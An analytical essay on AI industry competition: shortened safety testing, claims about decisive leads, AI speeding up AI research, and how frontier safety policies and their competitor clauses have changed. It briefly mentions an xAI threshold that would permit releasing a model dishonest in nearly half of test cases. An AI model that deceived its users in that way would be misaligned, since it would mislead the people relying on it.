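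The delay came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when another accident would have been especially damaging to OpenAI, so it is poor evidence of how the company treats a launch when nothing has gone publicly wrong. Anthropic told Mills that it too may hold back even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Records of how long each delay lasted, and what the company did in that time, would help show how much safety work the delays made possible.

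### Whether the witnesses blame competition

The Financial Times report links shortened testing to competition more directly than the other accounts do. Its sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. But one of them attributed the rush to demand for the product, which a company without competitors would also want to meet.

The other witnesses gave different causes. The Post's sources blamed a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. It fell the day before Google's annual conference, which the Post's article does not mention. Leike blamed a preference for products. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short testing periods and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side." A company with no competitors could impose the same limits.

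Some of the people who speak most clearly about competition say little about testing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," according to Fortune (2026). In Fortune's coverage the day before, a critic named Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both statements are about the decision to build the technology at all. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and resigned in February 2026, wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

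It is also hard to tell how common short tests are. Most sources are anonymous, so readers cannot judge how much each one saw, or whether some of the same people spoke to more than one newspaper. Employees who think the tests are adequate have little reason to call a journalist, which makes the problem look bigger than it is. Confidentiality agreements and the fear of losing access make it look smaller by discouraging people from speaking. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so the workers could warn the public about risks.

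None of these accounts identifies an accident that longer testing would have prevented. They support the claim that OpenAI has shortened testing to meet launch dates, and they give some reason to think pressure from rivals contributed. Company records would be better evidence of that pressure if they showed that managers repeatedly shortened planned tests soon after a rival's launch, but not at other times.

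## What company leaders say about being first and about their rivals

Leaders of AI companies tend to defend their speed in one of two ways. Some say that whoever reaches AGI first may win for good. Others say that if their company held back, a worse one would take its place. Both beliefs matter to safety even if they are wrong, because they give managers who hold them a reason to cut tests short.

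### The belief that the first firm wins

In spring 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to TechCrunch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of spending too little on AI was far greater than that of spending too much. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence was the bigger risk. A year later President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026).

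Of these statements, only Anthropic's pitch clearly describes a decisive advantage. Pichai's and Zuckerberg's would make sense even if a late firm lost only a few years of profit.

### How a lead could become permanent

The most important way a firm could keep its lead is by using AI to speed up AI research. The firm with the best model uses it to write code and run experiments, so it finishes the next model sooner, and that model speeds up the work again. Amodei wrote in a January 2025 essay that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He was writing about the United States and China, but the reasoning applies to companies too.

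A year later, at the annual meeting in Davos, Amodei said that AI cannot speed up some parts of this loop, such as chip manufacturing and training time, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected the loop to work in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer quickly. He was less sure about natural science, where checking an answer may require an experiment.

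The loop gives the leader a decisive advantage only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. Suppose firm A is three months ahead of firm B at the field's old pace. If A doubles its pace and B does not, A makes 24 months' worth of progress in the next year and B makes 12, so the gap grows from three months to 15. If both double their pace, the gap stays the same size, but B can cover it in six weeks instead of three months.

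A popular product could also extend a firm's lead, because users' corrections and complaints help the firm train a better model, which attracts more users. But followers without those users can still learn from the leader's model by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

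Switching costs, the trouble and expense of moving to another supplier, could also protect a leader. A company may have built its software around one model, and a chatbot may remember years of a person's conversations. Developers on OpenRouter switch easily, but ChatGPT's large share of mobile use suggests that consumers are more loyal or just like the product. Leaders also face pressure from cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes fears that such models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leading firms' profit margins.

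Success also attracts money and staff. A company with more revenue can buy more computing power and build a better model, which brings in more revenue. Todd calls this cycle a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* So far, it has not kept the leading firm ahead. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's grew tenfold, which let the smaller company catch up. The cycle may do more to shut out firms that cannot raise tens of billions of dollars.

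### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. More recent leaders have typically stayed ahead for about a month. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

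Open-weight models offer another test, because their developers often have less money and fewer chips than the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from the day a public proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score to the day that open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
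| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December 2026, it was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in computer security.

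Anthropic's 2023 forecast has not come true so far. At least three companies have models near the top, and followers match the leaders' public models within months. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to how easily knowledge about AI spreads through papers, copied outputs and researchers who change jobs. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the launch showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

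Knowledge may spread less easily in future. Hassabis named a pullback in open research as one limit on AI's pace (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Publishing less research slows every firm, but probably slows those behind the leaders more.

Counting the lag in days can also hide a growing gap in ability. If the leaders now improve twice as fast as before, a 93-day lag represents as much progress as a 186-day lag used to. These comparisons cover only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

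### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Its team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

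The main public evidence on how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

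That lower figure could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other firms' models. The close scores on Epoch AI's index in October are also evidence against a large public lead. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that public models alone could fit a steady pace with a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A lead could therefore be growing in models that rivals and the public cannot see.

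METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what doubling the rate of progress would require. Training compute also contributes to progress, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. If researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that the speedup is now about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

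Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic probably increased its computing power for experiments at the same time, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much work from researchers, but only twice as much if computing power for experiments also doubled.

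This dispute affects how long a lead would last. If the gains come mainly from the AI itself, the firm with the best internal model has an advantage that rivals cannot quickly buy. If the gains depend heavily on chips, a rival with enough of them can make the same gains, and Google makes its own chips. Rivals are also building the same loop. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

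Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that thought its lead was secure would have less reason to worry about helping rivals.

### Why a small chance can justify a large risk

The prospect of a decisive advantage can dominate a firm's decisions even if the firm thinks it unlikely. In an invented example, a firm is worth $1 trillion in an ordinary market, but there is a probability *q* that AGI instead gives the first firm to build it $50 trillion and leaves the others with nothing. A careful firm has a 30% chance of being first. Cutting tests raises this to 40% but adds a 3% chance of a disaster that destroys the firm.

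In trillions of dollars, being careful is worth

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.3 × 50 = 1 + 14*q*,

and cutting tests is worth

0.97 × [(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.4 × 50] = 0.97 × (1 + 19*q*).

Cutting tests is better for the firm whenever *q* is above about 0.7%. When *q* is 5%, cutting tests raises the firm's expected value from $1.70 trillion to $1.89 trillion, and it remains the better choice until the risk of disaster reaches almost 13%.

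The public, by contrast, gains little when one firm improves its chance of winning, because the other firms' chances fall. If the disaster would cost the public $100 trillion, a 3% risk costs it $3 trillion on average, about 16 times what the firm gains.

If the firm's leaders count the disaster as a loss of more than about $6.4 trillion to themselves, perhaps because they would die in it, care becomes the firm's better choice at *q* = 5%. The result depends on which unlikely outcomes the leaders take seriously. When Zuckerberg weighed wasting money against arriving late, he did not include the possibility of an accident.

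### Founders who distrusted the existing companies

The argument that a company should build AI before a rival does goes back to the founding of OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

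In September 2017, during a dispute among OpenAI's founders over who would control the company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared the fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They said the terms Musk wanted could let him become a dictator too. The emails, which became public through later litigation, suggest that the founders privately took the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously.

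Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 with a stronger emphasis on safety. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and incorporated xAI the same month. He later said a pause would be preferable but did not seem realistic. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure and planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

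Distrust of existing AI companies helped create four new ones in nine years. Whether this made AI safer depends on each founder's argument.

### "Someone worse will do it"

This argument holds only if somebody else would do the work anyway (replaceability), the new company is more careful than the one it displaces, and its arrival does not speed up everyone else.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless firm reaches AGI first and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful founder joins the race with a 25% chance of winning, the average risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. But joining helps only if the extra competition adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. If it adds 3 points, the average rises to 20.5%, which is worse than if the founder had stayed out.

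The premise that a careful company can join the race without speeding it up has the most historical evidence against it. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, and its ChatGPT led Google to declare a "code red" and tell its reviewers to work faster. Founders are also poor judges of how careful they are, and the people who left OpenAI to start safer companies evidently doubted that OpenAI was careful enough.

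A defender of OpenAI can reply that the race would have started anyway, because Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could have used it. The defender can add that a founder only has to be safer than the firm it displaces. It is plausible that someone would have launched a popular chatbot eventually, but an earlier start may still have done harm, since a few more years might have given safety research time to advance.

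### "We need a place at the frontier"

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argued in 2023 that researchers needed access to systems near human level because many serious problems might appear only in those systems. A leading company can also show regulators what is practical. Some companies' written safety policies rely on similar reasoning.

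This argument requires that the company's safety research and influence do more good than its products do harm by speeding up the race. It also requires that the researchers could not do the same work elsewhere. That second premise is weaker than it was in 2018, because anyone with enough computing power can now study an open-weight model about three months behind the public frontier, including its internal workings.

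But that does not give outsiders access to the strongest internal models, where new dangers may appear first. METR's assessment supports both sides. A small outside team learned a lot without building its own model, but only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence to publish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that this access led the evaluators to think Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

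The cost of staying at the frontier is a more serious difficulty. Anthropic trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it only for safety research. It said it waited to release Claude until the gap with the best public models had narrowed, which limited how much the release could add to the race. By December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison. A company that needs to sell the best model to pay for its research can no longer easily claim that it doesn't speed up the race. Anthropic could answer that a safety-minded company has more influence when it leads, but its case would then depend on how it uses that lead.

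### "China will not stop"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Vice President JD Vance had earlier warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Arbel and Tokson note. At Davos, Amodei also gave China as the reason companies could not simply slow down, saying an agreement with it would be very hard to enforce.

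This argument works only if Chinese developers can overtake American ones that wait, falling behind is worse than the danger of going fast, and American firms do little to speed up Chinese progress. Arbel and Tokson dispute the last premise. They argue that American advances help Chinese firms catch up because knowledge spreads so easily, and that each side takes the other's investment as proof that it is in a race. They accept that self-improving AI could be an exception, but only if its gains compound without running into limits on chips and electricity.

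Supporters can reply that Chinese companies have their own researchers and would keep going without American discoveries, but more slowly. Another reason Hassabis gave for not signing the 2023 letter was that chips would keep improving during a pause, so more people would be able to build dangerous AI when it ended.

These replies are strong objections to a long halt by American companies alone, but much weaker objections to a few more weeks of testing. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the leading American proprietary models on public scores, so a month's delay by the American companies would use up at most a third of that lead, and less if Chinese progress slowed too. The argument also doesn't cover rivalry between American companies. Amodei made a similar point at Davos, saying that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest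 would be "between me and Demis", and the two of them could work it out.

### How far to trust these statements

Leaders make these statements to people whose support they want. Anthropic's claim about an uncatchable lead appeared in a fundraising pitch. A founding story about a dangerous rival helps recruit researchers who worry about safety, and a warning about China helps persuade officials not to regulate. Limits on chip sales would also hurt Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic, so Anthropic gives up little when Amodei supports those limits.

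Private documents are better evidence, but they can also mislead. Altman was trying to win Musk's support in his 2015 email. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Musk published an extract from Brockman's diary in which Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman replied that Musk had cherry-picked the passages. Even if Brockman did want to be rich, he could also have believed that a rival was dangerous.

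Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that it would require coordination. On another panel, someone asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei did not endorse a pause, but said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline, with AGI five to ten years away. Anthropic was raising money that month, and the prospect of slower growth does not usually attract investors.

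Still, neither leader promised to do anything unless others did, and nobody expected every country to agree. A general slowdown could also suit companies already near the front. Lobbying is a stronger test of a company's position because it costs money and can change the law. New York legislator Alex Bores, who has criticised AI companies, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios.

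Transformer described the leaders as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Their statements fit an assurance game just as well, in which each firm would hold back if it were sure its rivals would too. Amodei's confidence that he could reach an understanding with Hassabis suggests an assurance game between the two companies, while the demand for an enforceable agreement with China suggests a prisoner's dilemma between the countries. Several leaders called for slower development in September 2026, and outsiders could then see whether the companies acted on those calls.

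## Safety policies compared: race to the top or to the bottom

Most frontier AI companies have published a frontier safety policy, a set of rules that says which safeguards the company must have in place if a model has certain dangerous abilities. These policies are more specific than leaders' speeches, and companies revise them in public, so they give some evidence of whether rivals push one another towards more safety or less. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, hoping that its competitors would follow.

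### How firms could compete on safety

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said the company aimed to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how this race to the top should work. When one company publishes a safety technique, others can copy it. Responsible practices also attract researchers, and sometimes customers and good press, which gives rivals a reason to match them. When it announced the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped such policies would become industry standards or help shape AI laws.

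Amodei's main evidence concerns recruitment. Amodei writes that once a few new hires have told the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some practice, those companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". Companies may become interested in a practice without adopting it, however, and Amodei has an obvious reason to believe that the strategy works. Comparing a dated list of the practices that candidates praised with the dates on which rivals adopted them would test the claim.

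Some evidence suggests that customers respond too. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which repeats an Axios report. But that dispute was front-page news, whereas few customers can tell whether one company's filter against biological weapons is better than another's.

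This kind of competition can spread safeguards that cost less than the profit a firm would lose by going without them. In an invented example, a safeguard costs $10 million, and if only one of two firms has it, customers worth $15 million in profit move to that firm. If firm B lacks the safeguard, firm A gains $5 million by adopting it. If B has it, A loses $10 million by adopting it and $15 million by refusing. Each firm therefore adopts it whatever the other does. Both end up $10 million poorer, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the public gets two safer products. If the safeguard cost $20 million, neither firm would adopt it.

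On this reasoning, competition should spread safeguards that are cheap and easy for outsiders to see, but not a long pause or very expensive security. Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy, since the leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

### How the policies spread

Frontier safety policies spread quickly after Anthropic's, and governments took up the idea at about the same time.

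| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, having asked leading companies to publish their safety policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies |
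| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish policies around the Paris summit, the deadline agreed in Seoul |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs a similar law, the RAISE Act |

By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted policies like Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

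Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months, and it counts this as a success. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Footnotes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are direct evidence that companies borrowed from each other's policies. In them, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

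But a company can also copy a rival's policy because it is well designed, without fearing the loss of staff or customers. The Seoul promise explains the later policies better than rivalry does, since several companies published theirs within days of the deadline. OpenAI's first policy is harder to explain, because it came after both Anthropic's policy and the British government's request. Rivalry and government pressure may also have worked together, if governments learned from Anthropic's policy what they could ask for.

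#### What the law added

The laws of 2025 made some of these voluntary practices compulsory. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code and covers harmful manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI had decided to deal with persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, saying that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. The subject's return to a formal safety framework is more likely due to legal requirements than to competition.

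Anthropic can still take some credit for the laws, since the policies served as a model for them. But unlike a race to the top, a law also binds firms whose customers and staff don't care about safety. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that the companies should have sought such laws much earlier. According to Atlas Daily, he told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary promises legally binding.

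Laws that penalize developers for breaking their own published frameworks, as California's does with fines of up to $1 million, also give developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal commitments and voluntary policies in separate documents. This lets them be more ambitious in the voluntary policies, but may make those promises harder to enforce.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

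In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the public had access to it.

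Landolt and colleagues model why early access helps defenders. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. As an invented example, suppose a new model gives each side a 50% chance per week of completing each step, except shipping, which always takes one week. On average, the defender then needs seven weeks to ship a patch and the attacker needs four to prepare an attack. If only the defender has the new model, and the attacker's older one gives a 25% chance per week, the attacker needs eight weeks on average. The patch then ships an average of one week before the attack is ready, although some users will be slow to install it.

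In the model, giving both sides the new AI at once does not help defenders and can leave them worse off. The developer does best by giving defenders a head start, even counting what it loses by delaying the public release. But Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer values the defenders' welfare, so the result may not hold for a firm interested only in profit. Their model also has only one developer. If a rival released an equally capable AI to everyone in the meantime, the defenders would lose their head start and Anthropic would still lose sales from the delay.

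Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview is better evidence for a race to the top than the spread of written policies, because the company gave up immediate sales. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example when it planned to limit access to Astra's hacking abilities. But that plan came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, and any developer would fear being blamed if criminals used its new model for a major attack. Legal and political pressure could therefore explain both decisions without any competition over safety.

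### Clauses that depend on rivals

Many safety policies contain a competitor clause, a passage that makes the company's duties depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's applies if another developer releases or develops a system with a dangerous level of ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements for that kind of ability, but only if it meets four conditions:

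1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The fourth condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it still allows a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocks only 40%. OpenAI could cut its own rate to 50% and still be more protective. Whether this would break the second condition, which OpenAI judges for itself, depends on how attackers behave. If an attacker asks each model once, and the results are independent, the chance of getting help from at least one rises from 62% to 80%. If the attacker can keep asking the rival's model until it helps,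 OpenAI's weaker filter adds almost nothing to the danger.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary launch decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or making the public acknowledgement it requires.

Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 has a broader clause with no such list of conditions. It says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's policy of the same month makes the comparison part of its thresholds. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so an ability may no longer count once a rival's product offers it. xAI's policy of August 2025 includes some limits that do not depend on competitors, but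 one is lenient enough to allow the release of a model that is dishonest in nearly half the cases in a test of honesty.

#### How Anthropic's clause changed

Anthropic's safety policy has always had an exception for the conduct of rivals, and that exception has broadened over time. The table follows the history by Williams and Freund.

| Version | Anthropic's starting point | What a careless rival changes |
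|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
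| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards, and recommend stronger ones for the whole industry | Anthropic has no duty to adopt the stronger ones alone, unless it has a clear lead |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, like the clause OpenAI introduced six months later, starts with strict requirements and lets the company relax them after a rival misbehaves. If OpenAI borrowed this idea along with the report formats, then copying between companies spread a way out of safety policies as well as the policies themselves. Version 3.0 instead starts with more modest duties, which become stricter if Anthropic's competitors are careful or far behind.

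An example is protection against government-backed hackers, a standard that the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic now includes it only in its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, so the change weakened its promises about future models.

### What triggers Anthropic's duties

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the duties that depend on competitors. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, it covers three situations:

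| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic leads.** It has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. The duty to delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
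| **Rivals are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or will soon have one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay as needed until it can |
| **A rival has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and that it could introduce it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay anything |

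A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. This happens if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also happens if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly causing much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in the case that most worries critics of the race, where several companies have highly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic also does not have to delay if it cannot find out how careful its rivals are, though it says it will use its best judgement when evidence is incomplete. Under the policy, Anthropic may still pause in any of these cases, and it says it would strongly consider doing so.

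These rules suit an assurance game, in which a firm is willing to be careful if its rivals are. If every company adopted them, they would all delay for safety only if each showed the others convincing evidence of its care. The third situation also fits the prediction that competition spreads cheap safeguards. Anthropic promises to copy a rival's improvement only if the cost is comparable, and it does not promise to hold back a model in the meantime.

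Appendix A became a practical matter in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A document dated 9 November said that Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model.

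The first situation can apply even before a model exists, if Anthropic will "imminently develop" it. But it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which Anthropic would struggle to find because OpenAI and Google have models that score close to its own in public tests. The second situation requires strong evidence about every close competitor's safeguards. Anthropic may therefore have reached the threshold without any duty to delay.

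### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic gives rivalry as a reason for the change. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before any rival had put it in that position.

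Anthropic's other reasons have less to do with competitors. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. It might also have needed some safeguards that no single company could put in place. RAND, for example, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

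Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They think a company should admit what it will not do rather than leave in place a promise it would break. The old policy could also reward self-deception, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might force a costly pause. Version 3.0 added regular Risk Reports, which cover some models that the public cannot use, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of rivals' models, it must explain the comparison. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

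Williams and Freund also object that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that other companies with policies modelled on Anthropic's may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding similar reports. They also say that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

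Mowshowitz judges the company more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that it broke promises people had relied on, though accepting that admitting the change openly was better than breaking the policy later. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, had publicly insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise.

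This loss of trust could make the race worse. When the company best known for safety withdraws a promise, rivals have less reason to believe the next one, and so less reason to be careful themselves. Mowshowitz fears the change will also leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

Version 3.0 is strong evidence that rivalry can weaken a written promise, because Anthropic names competition as a reason and designed the new duties around it. It is weaker evidence of how much rivalry mattered. The ambiguous tests and impossible security standards would have been a problem even without competitors, and blaming rivals is a convenient way to explain an unpopular decision. But a company with no competitors could have paused until it solved those problems, without fearing that someone less careful would overtake it.

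### Independent scorecards

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since December 2024. Its outside experts review evidence in several areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI, and give each company grades from A to F. The overall grades in the first three editions were:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
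| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic on this scale, Google DeepMind came closer, and Meta rose from the bottom grade. A race to the top would produce this pattern, but so would the Seoul promise and the new laws. The institute also changed its experts and measures between editions, which may account for some of the movement. Small changes may not mean much, since Zhipu fell from D to F and returned to D within a year.

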